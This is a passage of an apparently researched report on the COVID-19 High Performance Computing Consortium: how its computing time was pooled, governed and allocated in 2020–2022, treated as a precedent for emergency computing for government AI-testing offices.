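# The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium as a precedent for emergency computing in an AI crisis

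## Supercomputers and emergencies before March 2020

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium was a partnership of US government agencies, national laboratories, universities and technology firms that gave pandemic researchers free time on large computers. It ran from 22 March 2020 until about 2022. Its organisers pressed for a standing reserve of computing power for national emergencies. A similar arrangement might supply extra computing power to the public offices that test advanced AI systems. The Consortium's machines, the systems for applying to use them and some experience of emergency work existed before the pandemic.

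### What a supercomputer does

A supercomputer consists of many processors, connected by a fast internal network, that work on one problem at the same time. The processors are grouped into nodes, each comparable to a powerful server. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2019. It had about 2.4 million processor cores and drew about 10 megawatts of electricity.

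An ordinary computer could in principle do the same calculations as a supercomputer, but often too slowly to be useful. Early in 2020, two researchers at Oak Ridge used Summit to simulate how more than 8,000 compounds might bind to the spike protein of the new coronavirus, and produced a ranked list of 77 for further study. The simulations took "a day or two", rather than months on a normal computer, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Early research on existing drug compounds via supercomputing could combat coronavirus* (2020). The researchers stressed that laboratory experiments still had to show whether any of the compounds worked.

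Supercomputer speed is usually measured in petaflops. One petaflop is a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations a second. According to Indiana University's *Understand measures of supercomputer performance and storage system capacity*, a person doing one calculation every second would need about 31.7 million years to match what a one-petaflop machine does in one second.

Any such figure depends on how the machine's speed was calculated or measured. Manufacturers usually quote the theoretical peak, calculated from the number of processors, their clock speed and the number of operations each can perform at a time. Summit's peak was 200.8 petaflops. It reached 148.6 on the standard benchmark used for the world ranking, according to TOP500's *November 2019* (2019). In mid-2019, TOP500 recorded 2.9 petaflops, under 2% of the peak, on a second benchmark that more closely resembles many scientific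 simulations.

Nameplate capacity is the combined peak speed of all the machines to which a pool's members offer access. It is a poor guide to how much computing researchers receive, because an owner can offer access to a machine but give them only a small part of its time. On Summit, for example, the largest user programme, which is entitled to 60% of the available hours, used about 22.5 million node-hours in 2020, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2021), which runs the machine. (A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour.) If that was the programme's full share, Summit had roughly 37 million node-hours available that year. The Consortium's 21 projects on Summit received 2.3 million of them, or about 6%, whereas a nameplate total would include all of Summit's 200.8 petaflops.

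Those 2.3 million node-hours were allocations, each a grant of computing time on a particular machine to a particular project. A team with an allocation of 1,000 node-hours can run 100 nodes for ten hours, or ten nodes for 100 hours. NCSA's *XSEDE Proposal Webinar* (2016), a training session by the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, compares a project to a bank account of computing time, except that the balance normally lapses after a year.

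### Who owned the large machines

In November 2019, five of the world's ten fastest ranked computers were in the United States, and four of those belonged to Department of Energy laboratories.

| World rank | Machine | Host | Benchmark speed (petaflops) | Peak speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 148.6 | 200.8 |
| 2 | Sierra | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 94.6 | 125.7 |
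| 5 | Frontera | University of Texas | 23.5 | 38.8 |
| 7 | Trinity | Los Alamos and Sandia National Laboratories | 20.2 | 41.5 |
| 10 | Lassen | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 18.2 | 23.1 |

*Source: TOP500.*

Not all of this computing capacity was open to civilian researchers. Sierra was a classified system, and Livermore ran Lassen, a smaller machine of the same design, as its unclassified counterpart.

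The National Science Foundation (NSF), the second large public funder, paid for machines that universities operated, including Frontera, Stampede2, Bridges, Comet and Jetstream. Some universities also had their own machines. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, for example, ran AiMOS, an IBM-built system that ranked 24th in the world at 8 petaflops. NASA had its own computing centres, which served Earth science and other fields. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rented out computing in their data centres. The world ranking includes only machines whose owners submit a result, so it is a poor measure of how much computing capacity the cloud firms had.

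### How a researcher normally obtained time

Each owner had its own procedure, and for large amounts of time all the public ones were slow.

The main route to the Department of Energy's biggest machines was a yearly competition called INCITE. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility set a deadline of 21 June 2019 for proposals to use computing time in 2020. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *In its 15th year, INCITE advances open science with supercomputer grants* (2019) reports that the 47 winning projects learned of their awards five months later, on 18 November. A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, controlled 20% of Summit's hours. The Department of Energy's *ASCR Allocation Policy* (2017) lists national emergencies among the programme's purposes and allows proposals at any time of year, though still subject to peer review. The Consortium's hours on Summit later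 came from this programme. Laboratory directors also reserved about a tenth of the time to give out at their own discretion, in small amounts and at any time. The drug screening at Oak Ridge used this discretionary time.

XSEDE, an NSF programme, ran a shared application and allocation system for the agency's academic supercomputers across the country, so a researcher could apply in one place for time at any of several universities. The system handled nearly 2,000 requests a year, according to *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the account by the Consortium's organisers.

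XSEDE decided on large requests four times a year. Its procedures, which XSEDE (2019) set down a few months before the pandemic, give the following calendar for one round:

- 15 December to 15 January: researchers submit proposals.
- Late January: staff check eligibility and the amounts requested.
- February: members of a committee of about 60 volunteer scientists review the proposals.
- Early March: the committee meets and recommends awards.
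- 15 March: applicants learn the outcome.
- 1 April: computing begins.

This took eleven weeks from deadline to first use. Small "start-up" allocations were much faster. CIPRES's *Step 2. Organize Information for the Allocation Request*, a guide for biologists, describes a review within a few days, but with a limit of 50,000 processor-hours for the year. That is enough to run 1,000 processors for about two days, which would let a team test its software but do little more.

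XSEDE's next regular round for large allocations opened on 15 March 2020. A researcher applying in that round would have submitted a proposal by 15 April, waited for a committee meeting in early June, and started computing on 1 July. The principal investigator also had to work at a US institution.

There was also no idle capacity to draw on in a crisis. In one March round, researchers asked XSEDE for 917 million hours and received 324 million, about a third, according to HPCwire's *17M Worth of XSEDE NSF Computing Resources Allocated to Deserving Researchers*. When the committee recommended more time than the machines could supply, XSEDE staff and the host centres first moved projects from overbooked machines to less crowded ones, then cut the awards by formula. On machines this full, hours for an emergency have to come from a discretionary share or from time that would otherwise go to other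 research.

XSEDE had a working system for receiving and reviewing proposals and matching them to machines with different owners, which would matter a great deal in March 2020. Staff ran it every quarter with experienced reviewers. It covered only the machines in the NSF's portfolio.

### Earlier emergencies

The public owners of supercomputers had also made exceptions to their own rules before March 2020. They provided surge compute, the usual term for computing power that an organization does not normally have but can obtain within days for a limited period.

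The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, causing an oil spill. Less than two weeks later, researchers in Texas, North Carolina and Indiana who had modelled hurricane storm surges along the same coast began to receive calls. Emergency teams wanted to know where the oil would enter the marshes, and the hurricane model already contained a detailed map of the coastline. Work started around 10 May. A request for supercomputer time would normally have taken months to approve, according to UT Austin's *UT researchers map oil spill destruction* (2010). The Texas Advanced Computing Center lent the team hours from its own share in the meantime, and on 28 May TeraGrid, the forerunner of XSEDE, granted an emergency allocation of one million hours on the Ranger supercomputer.

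With that time the team produced 72-hour forecasts of the Gulf's currents one to four times a day, each taking three to four hours. Tracing the oil was harder, because the program for it was old and the team had to rewrite it to run on many processors at once. They were still rewriting it on 10 June, seven weeks after the explosion and two weeks after the allocation. By late July the researchers had run thousands of simulations, according to UT Austin's *Important insights to Gulf oil spill gleaned from modeling past hurricanes* (2010).

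The response to the Fukushima nuclear accident differed because a standing service already existed. The National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center at Livermore predicts how hazardous material spreads through the air, and the Department of Energy activated it on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake. Its staff already had weather models, dispersion software and computers. They supplied forecasts, dose estimates for hypothetical releases and predictions of when radioactive material might arrive. The centre had produced more than 300 analyses and predictions by the time active operations ended in late May (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Ten-year anniversary of Fukushima observed*). Even so, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) acknowledges that the work strained its computers and staff.

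Brase and colleagues also list hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires and space missions in jeopardy among the emergencies in which computing has helped, and they describe the practice before COVID-19 as ad hoc. That seems fair overall, but less so for the Livermore centre, which had a defined task and a department entitled to request its help. The new virus raised questions in molecular biology, epidemiology and hospital logistics all at once, and no existing service covered them all.

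### The separate efforts of early March 2020

By the second week of March 2020 most of the large owners were already doing something about the virus, each on its own.

On 5 March, the National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Dear Colleague Letter* (2020) invited urgent proposals for data and software work on COVID-19 and allowed applicants to request time on Frontera, Stampede2, Bridges, Comet and Jetstream. Requests for computing time had to accompany a grant proposal, and applicants had to contact an NSF office before submitting. The companion call for research proposals covered only non-medical, non-clinical work.

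Oak Ridge announced its drug-screening results the same day. The Department of Energy was setting up a National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory, which would open its research facilities, including its supercomputers, to work on the pandemic. The department's computing centres were already working on the structure of the virus, drug screening, antibody design and epidemiology.

Brase and colleagues list the other efforts under way at about that time, without dates for the firms' programmes:

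- Rensselaer offered COVID-19 researchers access to AiMOS.
- Microsoft was starting several projects in parallel, including AI for Health and a grant to the University of Washington's medical school.
- Google had several efforts in progress, among them $20 million in cloud credits through the Harvard Global Health Institute, a public dataset programme and a drug-screening project with Harvard Medical School.
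- Amazon had launched an initiative on diagnostics.
- NASA's centres were studying how the fall in air traffic affected air pollution.

The organisers write that a broader and better coordinated effort was plainly necessary but say little about why. The way computing time was allocated suggests several reasons. A biologist with a promising idea but no experience of supercomputing had to find out which owners were offering time, whether she was eligible and which machine suited her problem, then apply to each owner separately. No owner could see the whole demand. XSEDE's staff moved projects among the NSF's machines every quarter, but nobody had the job of moving a project from Summit, when it was full, to a suitable cloud service with room. Nor did anyone compare proposals across owners, so two groups could use scarce hours on nearly the same screening while a better proposal waited elsewhere.

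It is uncertain how much this slowed research. No one appears to have measured the delay or duplication, and the description of the earlier efforts as uncoordinated comes from the people who later coordinated them. The Oak Ridge screening also shows that a researcher inside a national laboratory could use the world's fastest ranked computer without a consortium. Access was mainly a problem for researchers outside the laboratories, who were most of the world's COVID-19 researchers. A single place to apply, with a quick answer, would have helped them.

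A government AI body, meaning a public technical office that tests advanced AI systems, could face a comparable need. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. If a widely used AI system turned out to have a dangerous capability, such a body might need surge compute to run many more tests in a few days than its usual computers allow.

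## How the Consortium was set up in March 2020

By the evening of Sunday 22 March 2020, eleven days after the first conversations about the idea, researchers could apply in one place for time on many of the largest American computers. Almost everything on record about that period comes from the organisers, who agree closely on the order of events.

### From 11 to 26 March

On Wednesday 11 and Thursday 12 March, staff at IBM and others in supercomputing began discussing how to organise help, according to Brase and colleagues. Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, wanted to connect scientists working on the virus with the owners of large machines. Over the weekend of 14 and 15 March, his colleague Michael Rosenfield took the idea to three Department of Energy laboratories (Oak Ridge, Lawrence Livermore and Argonne), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Rensselaer. All five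 liked the idea. By Monday 16 March, the group had a concept in which government, industry and universities would pool computing time and give it away to COVID-19 researchers.

The next day Gil called Michael Kratsios, the US Chief Technology Officer, who worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Kratsios gave the job to Jake Taylor, OSTP's assistant director for quantum information science, and told Paul Dabbar, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science. Dabbar assigned Barbara Helland from the department's civilian computing programme and Thuc Hoang from the one that supports nuclear weapons work. Taylor contacted Manish Parashar, who ran the NSF's office for computing infrastructure, and Parashar suggested taking applications through XSEDE.

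IBM began building a website on Wednesday 18 March. On Thursday, Taylor and Parashar called John Towns of the University of Illinois, who led XSEDE, and asked for its support. Taylor recalls in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* that he spent the same day negotiating with the Department of Energy, the NSF and NASA over the use of federal machines, and with firms over the use of theirs. Gil writes in Scientific American's *Inside the Global Race to Fight COVID-19 Using the World’s Fastest Supercomputers* that the partners also set up one committee to judge proposals and another to match them to machines. By the end of the week, there was an executive committee of nine: three people from IBM, four from federal agencies, James Brase of Livermore, and Towns.

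Towns's team had the application system ready on Sunday 22 March. The President announced the Consortium at a coronavirus briefing that evening (White House, 2020). The main website went live on Monday, the first proposal arrived on Tuesday 24 March, and the first project started on Thursday 26 March.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First talks, 11 March | Announcement, 22 March | 11 |
| First talks, 11 March | First project, 26 March | 15 |
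| Gil's call to Kratsios, 17 March | Announcement, 22 March | 5 |
| Gil's call to Kratsios, 17 March | First project, 26 March | 9 |
| Request to XSEDE, 19 March | Application system ready, 22 March | 3 |
| First proposal, 24 March | First project, 26 March | 2 |

Brase and colleagues write that the partners formed the Consortium "within a week", which is correct if counted from the call to the White House to the announcement. But the first talks took place eleven days before the announcement, and computing began four days after it. Other participants give slightly different timelines. Taylor's account, headed "Five days in March", starts on the Wednesday. *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, an opinion article in Scientific American by the scheme's supporters, puts the launch on 23 March, a week after the decision to go ahead.

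The nine days from the call to the first project are probably the most useful figure for anyone planning a similar arrangement, because they run from a request to government to actual use. They don't include the time before anyone made the request. Bronson Messer, the Oak Ridge computing facility's director of science, told the trade magazine DCD that Oak Ridge had its first COVID-19 project on Summit at the beginning of February. The first Consortium project came more than seven weeks later. No office was responsible for deciding whether the emergency called for pooled computing, so the effort began only when a company executive thought of it and knew whom to call.

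### The founding members

The White House launch statement lists fourteen organisations that had volunteered free computing time:

- five firms: IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise;
- two universities: MIT and Rensselaer;
- five Department of Energy laboratories: Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia;
- two federal agencies: the NSF and NASA.

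Some contributors specified what they were offering. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, which oversees Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, promised ten supercomputers. MIT offered its two most powerful machines, Satori and TX-GAIA. The NSF's contribution, led by Frontera, came to about 84 petaflops that spring, according to *Why are supercomputers so important for COVID-19 research?*, Gibson's interview with Parashar.

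Three days after the launch, *IBM Helps Bring Supercomputers Into the Global Fight Against COVID-19* (Gil, 2020) put the total at 16 systems and more than 330 petaflops. The petaflops figure was the systems' combined rated maximum, and Summit's peak speed alone would account for about three-fifths of it.

The participants disagree about who led the Consortium. The White House said it led the effort with the Department of Energy and IBM. Dabbar (2020), in *Running with the Speed of Science in the Race Against COVID-19*, credits OSTP and Kratsios with leading it and describes himself and Gil as its co-chairs. MIT News named the Department of Energy, the NSF and NASA as the leaders. The disagreement matters little for the chronology, but it is a reason to be cautious about any one participant's explanation of why things went well.

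No health agency was on the list. The founders had called people they knew, who were the owners of computers. The President said the members would work with the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Brase and colleagues later wrote that early collaboration with that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal disaster agency and medical providers could have made the Consortium considerably more useful for patient care and epidemiology.

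Within a week of the scheme becoming public, more than a dozen other organisations had asked to join, according to the Department of Energy's *Q&A with Under Secretary Paul Dabbar on the COVID-19 High Performance Computing* (2020). Later members included the chip makers AMD, Intel and NVIDIA and public computing bodies in Japan, South Korea, Britain, Switzerland and Sweden, as listed in the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *Who We Are*.

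### The statement of intent

The founding members signed no contract with one another. According to Brase and colleagues, they agreed to a simple statement of intent, under which each of them would:

- provide its computing facilities and expertise to COVID-19 researchers at no cost;
- take part at its own risk, without liability to the other members;
- make no attempt to influence or restrict the others.

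A year later, Gil told a panel that the members had worked together "without exchange of money or contracts", Route Fifty reported. The work was also unpaid. DCD reported that members were meeting three days a week in the summer of 2020, and that many of the scientists involved were keeping up their other laboratory and national security work.

The liability clause probably saved the most time. Lawyers negotiating an agreement between large organisations have to settle who pays if something goes wrong, such as when one member's machine fails halfway through a project that another member is supporting. Under the statement, each member bore its own losses, which left much less to negotiate. The clause against influencing or restricting one another presumably helped firms that compete in cloud computing to sit on the same committees.

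Once the Consortium had matched a project to a machine, the researcher went through the host's normal onboarding. Brase and colleagues write that this was the only point at which anyone had to sign an agreement. Dabbar said in March 2020 that the host and the project team would discuss any specific terms between themselves. In his Belfer Center account, Taylor describes the Consortium as a fast track into a process that each partner already had. The Consortium suggested matches but did not direct how partners used their machines. A laboratory or cloud firm could therefore join over a weekend without rewriting its rules for users.

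This loose arrangement gave researchers few guarantees. The organisers mention no minimum amount of computing that members had to supply and no minimum length of membership. Members did supply computing, but neither researchers nor agencies could make them do so.

The Consortium also supported only open, publishable research, which excluded confidential commercial work. Its machines belonged to a mixture of public and private owners, and it had no written terms on who owned results or who could see data. A drug company will usually want such terms before it runs anything on someone else's computer. Brase and colleagues think the restriction to open research probably reduced the Consortium's effectiveness, especially for private-sector work on treatments. The Department of Energy later concluded that intellectual property policies have to be in place beforehand if private firms are to take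 part on a large scale. A contract covering proprietary work would have taken longer than five days to negotiate, and the organisers chose to start without one.

### Why it went so quickly

Participants and observers have offered several explanations for how quickly the Consortium was set up. Nobody can isolate the effect of each factor from a single case, but the order of events gives some idea of what each can and cannot explain.

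Of the explanations for the Consortium's quick launch, the existing application system has the strongest evidence. XSEDE already had the software, staff and reviewers. Parashar told Gibson that the XSEDE team "basically built the portal for the consortium over a weekend", which fits the three days between the request to Towns and the launch. The adapted system worked from the start, while work that required new connections between members was not done, which also supports this explanation. XSEDE's system for managing accounts and recording each project's computing use did not cover the machines of all the new members, and Brase and colleagues say there was no time to connect them. As a result, the Consortium lacked usage data, and matching and onboarding were harder than they needed to be. The application system does not, however, explain why fourteen organisations agreed to take part.

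Taylor attributes the Consortium's quick setup to trust. He had helped build the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry group for quantum technology. That work took about three years. It began with an industry day at a government institute, followed by talks with possible non-profit hosts, a requirement in a 2018 law to explore the idea, and a series of informal agreements that prepared for formal ones. The group started with about 160 members. Taylor writes that he could follow the same steps much faster in March 2020 because OSTP had recently worked with the same agencies and firms to update the government's supercomputing strategy.

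The quantum group was meant to last and needed formal agreements, while the supercomputing one was an emergency measure that did without them. Leaving out this step, the slowest one, explains some of the difference between three years and five days, so the comparison shows less than it seems to. Taylor himself says that light legal agreements allowed the partners to start in days. He was also writing to support his thesis that research communities can serve as a strategic reserve in a crisis.

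The people IBM approached first are better evidence for trust, since many of them had dealt with the company before. IBM had built Summit for Oak Ridge and AiMOS for Rensselaer. Gil co-chaired a joint AI laboratory with MIT, according to Constellation Research's *Dario Gill*. He was also one of the President's outside science advisers. PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science* (2020), the minutes of a meeting that June, lists him as a council member and Kratsios as an invited speaker. An executive without those connections might have waited much longer for an answer. Trust of this kind explains the core group better than it explains the later members, many of whom asked to join after seeing the announcement.

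The timing shows what the White House contributed. After six days, at the time of the call to Kratsios, IBM had a concept and the goodwill of five institutions. Over the next five days, three federal agencies and IBM's main competitors in cloud computing joined, and the group launched publicly. Kratsios could directly reach Dabbar, who could instruct both the civilian and nuclear sides of his department. OSTP was also better placed than IBM to invite Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because it did not compete with them. According to Gil, Taylor called the major owners of machines.

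The White House also imposed a deadline. Taylor's team had aimed from the first evening to launch by Monday, but OSTP then said that the President would introduce the scheme on Sunday. Brase and colleagues write that the Consortium was "luckily" ready, which suggests the organisers knew that such a deadline can force a launch before the system works.

Some of the firms' motives were probably commercial. The launch statement quoted IBM, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and IBM published Gil's own announcement through a newswire for corporate responsibility news. Futurum Group's *IBM Leads High Performance Computing Consortium to Expand COVID-19 Fight* called it a "strong and timely move" by the company. IBM's staff started on the website a day before anyone asked XSEDE to handle applications, although researchers needed a website to find the scheme. A Google manager told DCD that her company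 had gone into a mode of "serving first and business later", which is consistent with both public service and commercial motives.

There are good reasons not to overstate the role of publicity. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were setting up or running their own COVID-19 programmes and could have had publicity from those without sharing it with competitors. Publicity also does little to explain why agency officials and XSEDE's staff worked through a weekend. DCD's reporter spoke to researchers off the record and was convinced that the cooperation was real. The prospect of good coverage, or of being conspicuously absent, may well have made it easier for a company's management to agree to join, but no one has published evidence that it was decisive.

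All the participants mention the shared threat. The opinion article in Scientific American attributes the speed to "shared urgency", experience and trust. For some, the threat was also personal. Gil learned that week that his cousin in Spain, a doctor, had tested positive. Urgency helps explain why competitors gave away computing time and accepted the risk of doing so. Dabbar told DCD that getting private firms to take part without contracts or payment "has not been the normal interaction".

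Yet the threat was just as real in the first ten days of March, when most of the large owners were already working on the virus but no one had coordinated their efforts. Taylor writes that inside government, too, everyone wanted to help, but often nobody had a clear idea of what result would matter. Turning that willingness into a plan took Gil's proposal and an official with the authority to pursue it. The willingness did not fully extend to China. Dabbar told DCD that the United States was wary of working with China because of security concerns and differences over scientific openness.

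### What a government could prepare in advance

The application system is the easiest of these conditions to keep ready, because ordinary researchers use it, and so test it, all year round. Brase and colleagues wanted other practical preparations, including standing authorisations to use government supercomputers in an emergency. A government could also draft terms on liability beforehand, and it would have to draft terms on confidential work beforehand, because the organisers could not produce them in a week. The panel that Gil addressed in 2021 asked for agreements on data and intellectual property before the next crisis, and for well-resourced drills. "It seems that we're improvising a bit," Gil said in an interview at about that time, as Route Fifty reported.

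Officials could decide in advance who may declare that an emergency requires extra computing, and whom that person calls. Had they done so before the pandemic, they might have saved some of the six days between the first talks at IBM and the call to Kratsios, and perhaps some of the roughly five weeks between the first COVID-19 project on Summit and those talks. Such a plan would not guarantee the personal attention that senior White House staff gave the Consortium once they heard of it.

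Trust is harder to preserve. Regular joint work and exercises help, and Taylor (2020), in *The Public-Purpose Consortium*, makes building a community one of his five principles for partnerships of this kind. But much of the trust in March 2020 was between particular people, and by 2022 Taylor, Kratsios and Dabbar had all left the posts they held when they set up the Consortium. Kratsios had returned by October 2025 as director of OSTP, according to Statecraft, and Gil has since taken Dabbar's former post at the Department of Energy, according to Constellation Research. Both founders came into government through ordinary political appointments, which it could not have counted on when the Consortium ended.

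A government cannot arrange in advance for a shared threat like COVID-19, or for the generosity that came with it. Dabbar estimated in June 2020 that the resources members made available, as opposed to those researchers used, would have cost more than $1 billion at commercial prices. If owners of computing resources were less willing to donate them in another emergency, a government would have to pay them or find legal authority to require their help.

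## How computing time was allocated, 2020 to 2022

The Consortium handled applications far faster than the ordinary programmes did. Its members kept reasonably good records of how many proposals they received and approved, but much poorer records of the computing time used. Nobody knows how much time researchers used in total, because the members never shared a system for counting it.

### From proposal to first run

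Applicants submitted a description of their work, no more than two pages long, through a website that XSEDE hosted. MICDE, a computing institute at the University of Michigan, passed the instructions on to its researchers, who were to leave out anything proprietary, because staff at several member organisations would read the proposals, and to expect to publish their results openly.

Volunteer scientists from many organisations then reviewed the proposal. According to Brase and colleagues, they applied five published criteria:

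- the potential benefit to the COVID-19 response;
- the feasibility of the technical approach;
- the need for high-performance computing;
- the team's knowledge and experience of such computing;
- the estimated amount of computing required.

Three of the five are about supercomputing rather than the disease. That makes sense for a body lending supercomputers, but a hospital group with good data and no experience of large machines would have been at a disadvantage. The organisers write that groups working on patient care used the Consortium less early on than those in basic science and drug development. They don't say whether the patient-care groups applied and were rejected or never applied.

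In 2020 the expert committees met every day at 11 a.m., according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC). They sent their recommendations to a matching committee, made up of representatives of the members that supplied computing. The matching committee assigned projects to machines that afternoon, and computing could start as early as the next morning. Applicants could ask for a machine or cloud service they already knew, and the committee either granted the request or found a suitable alternative.

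Onboarding came next and differed from host to host. At Oak Ridge, the researcher's institution had to sign a user agreement, the laboratory checked the project against export control rules, and the lead researcher agreed to monitor the work, according to *COVID-19 Efforts at OLCF*, Tourassi's 2020 presentation to a Department of Energy advisory committee. Oak Ridge did not repeat the scientific review, but it asked Consortium projects for weekly progress reports. Awards on Summit were typically 50,000 to 100,000 node-hours, enough to run 100 nodes for three to six weeks. The laboratory's discretionary programme normally gave at most about 20,000 node-hours for a year, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility.

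The organisers had expected onboarding to be slow, but staff at the hosts gave these requests priority, and it usually took a day or two.

Thomas Cheatham's team at the University of Utah, which was designing small protein fragments to block an enzyme, applied on Sunday 29 March 2020 and was approved that Tuesday, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. It received time on Blue Waters in Illinois and on Frontera and Longhorn in Texas. In XSEDE's next ordinary round for large requests, Cheatham would have started computing on 1 July. He said the Consortium had helped most through "the ready and immediate access" rather than just the size of the award. The process best suited applicants like Cheatham, who had used NSF-funded supercomputers for years and already had a method from work on Ebola.

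The Consortium opened the machines to project leaders outside the United States, whom XSEDE's normal rules excluded. By July 2020, about a quarter of its proposals came from other countries, Gil told Nextgov.

### Who made the decisions

The Consortium had no formal agreement among its members, but it had a board and committees. The table gives their membership in November 2021.

| Body | Task | Members |
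|---|---|---|
| Executive Board | Final decisions, including on new members | Dario Gil of IBM (chair), Barbara Helland of the Department of Energy (executive director), and people from Amazon, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Microsoft, NASA, the NSF, Rensselaer and the University of Texas |
| Science and Computing Executive Committee | Daily operations | People from the Department of Energy, Livermore, the University of Illinois, the NSF and IBM |
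| Scientific Review Sub-Committee | Judging proposals | Scientists from many organisations, led by John Towns and James Brase |
| Computing Matching Sub-Committee | Assigning projects to machines | Representatives of the suppliers, also led by Brase and Towns |
| Membership and Alliances Committee | Handling requests to join | Led by Michael Rosenfield of IBM |

*Source: Brase and colleagues.*

The board met weekly at first and later monthly. Every organisation on it supplied computing or paid for machines that did, so the people who set policy could also get their own organisations to carry it out. Suppliers' staff also sat on the matching committee, so a host presumably heard of a project before it arrived and could say whether its machine was suitable.

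The arrangement gave the suppliers a possible conflict of interest. A cloud firm might favor the projects most likely to make news, or those whose researchers could become paying customers. No one has published evidence that this happened, and scientific review came before matching, which limited the opportunity for favoritism. But the same two people led both sub-committees, and neither the researchers who used the machines nor any health agency had a seat on the board.

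Adding a supplier took longer than approving a project. An applicant for membership described what it would offer free of charge, OSTP vetted the request, and the executive committee made a recommendation to the board. Dell began the process in April 2020 and needed about a month. The State Department began discussing Japan's membership in mid-April, and Japan's Fugaku, which had just been ranked the world's fastest computer, joined in late June.

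### How many proposals, and how many succeeded

Besides the organisers' paper, the main sources for counts of proposals and projects are Nextgov's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium Shifts Focus to Patient Outcomes* (2020) and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the government report that proposed a standing successor to the consortium.

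| Date | Proposals | Projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2020 | 50 submitted | | Brase and colleagues |
| 23 April 2020 | | 27 selected | Tourassi |
| 9 May 2020 | 100 submitted | | Brase and colleagues |
| 1 July 2020 | More than 148 received | 78 approved, 68 running | Nextgov |
| November 2020 | 175 | 91 active | Nextgov |
| October 2021 | Over 180 reviewed | Over 100 running or completed | National Science and Technology Council |
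| March 2022 | Over 200 reviewed | Over 115 supported | Brase and colleagues |

The COVID-19 HPC Consortium accepted a little over half of the proposals it received. The rate works out at 53% from the July 2020 figures and about 57% from those for March 2022, but the counts are too imprecise to show that it rose. They use the terms "approved", "running", "active" and "supported", which mean different things. Ten of the projects approved by 1 July 2020 had not yet started, and a count of active projects leaves out any that have finished. Proposals still awaiting a decision lower the apparent rate. Most of the later figures are also rounded minimums. The organisers' paper is dated March 2022, but its breakdown of projects by subject dates from November 2021. The consortium's home page later gave a total of 114 projects, while the paper gave "over 115".

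About half of the proposals the Consortium ever received arrived in the first seven weeks. Researchers submitted about two a day until early May, just under one a day from then until July, and one or two a week until November. Over the next sixteen months they submitted roughly two a month. The organisers therefore most needed to review proposals quickly at the start, when they had had the least time to prepare.

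### What 600 petaflops meant

The Consortium's advertised capacity grew from more than 330 petaflops at launch to 418 with 33 members by 23 April, 485 by July, and 600 with 43 members by November. The final total was 603 petaflops and 42 members.

These figures are all based on rated peak speed. Summit and Fugaku accounted for nearly half of the final total, but the list of machines on the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's home page counts them differently. It includes about 89 of Fugaku's 537 petaflops, the part that its operators were bringing into use early for work on COVID-19. It includes all 200 of Summit's petaflops, although most of Summit's time still belonged to other research.

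The nameplate total overstates the share of the supercomputers that COVID-19 researchers could use, but it may also leave out the commercial clouds altogether. The same list includes many types of rented machine from Google, IBM and Microsoft but gives no petaflops for any of them. At the launch, the Department of Energy had also described the cloud services as an addition to the 330 petaflops, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020).

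Summit is the best-documented example of the gap. If Consortium projects had used their 2.3 million node-hours evenly between late March and the end of 2020, they would have kept about 345 of the machine's 4,608 nodes busy. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 15 petaflops, compared with the 200 petaflops counted for Summit in the total.

No such calculation is possible for the whole pool. To see how far its 600 petaflops could exceed what researchers received, suppose that members gave the Consortium an average of 5% of their machines' time and that programs ran at a tenth of peak speed. Both figures are invented. The pool would then have supplied the equivalent of 30 petaflops running continuously, and researchers would have got about 3 petaflops of actual calculation. With a 20% share, the results would be 120 and 12 petaflops.

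In place of a common record, there is only a set of figures from individual hosts:

| Host | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (Summit) | 2.3 million node-hours | Time allocated to 21 Consortium projects in 2020 | Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility |
| Berkeley (Cori) | 2.5 million node-hours | Time allotted to COVID-19 research, April to early November 2020 | Berkeley Lab's *NERSC Supports COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020) |
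| Texas (Frontera) | 1.5 million node-hours | Time used for work on the virus in April 2020 | The Next Platform |
| Pittsburgh (several machines) | 18 million processor-hours | Time used by 12 COVID-19 projects | PSC |

These figures can't be meaningfully added together. Some are for time granted and others for time used, which can differ widely. A month after the launch, for example, Oak Ridge had allocated 1.25 million node-hours to eight COVID-19 projects, which had used 287,000 of them, according to Tourassi. Only the first row is limited to Consortium projects. The units also differ, since a node on Summit has nearly nine times the peak speed of a node on Frontera.

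Without a shared accounting system, the board presumably could not see which projects had left computing hours unused and give that time to others. The gap in the data also means that nobody can work out afterwards how much computing a given result needed.

### What other researchers and staff gave up

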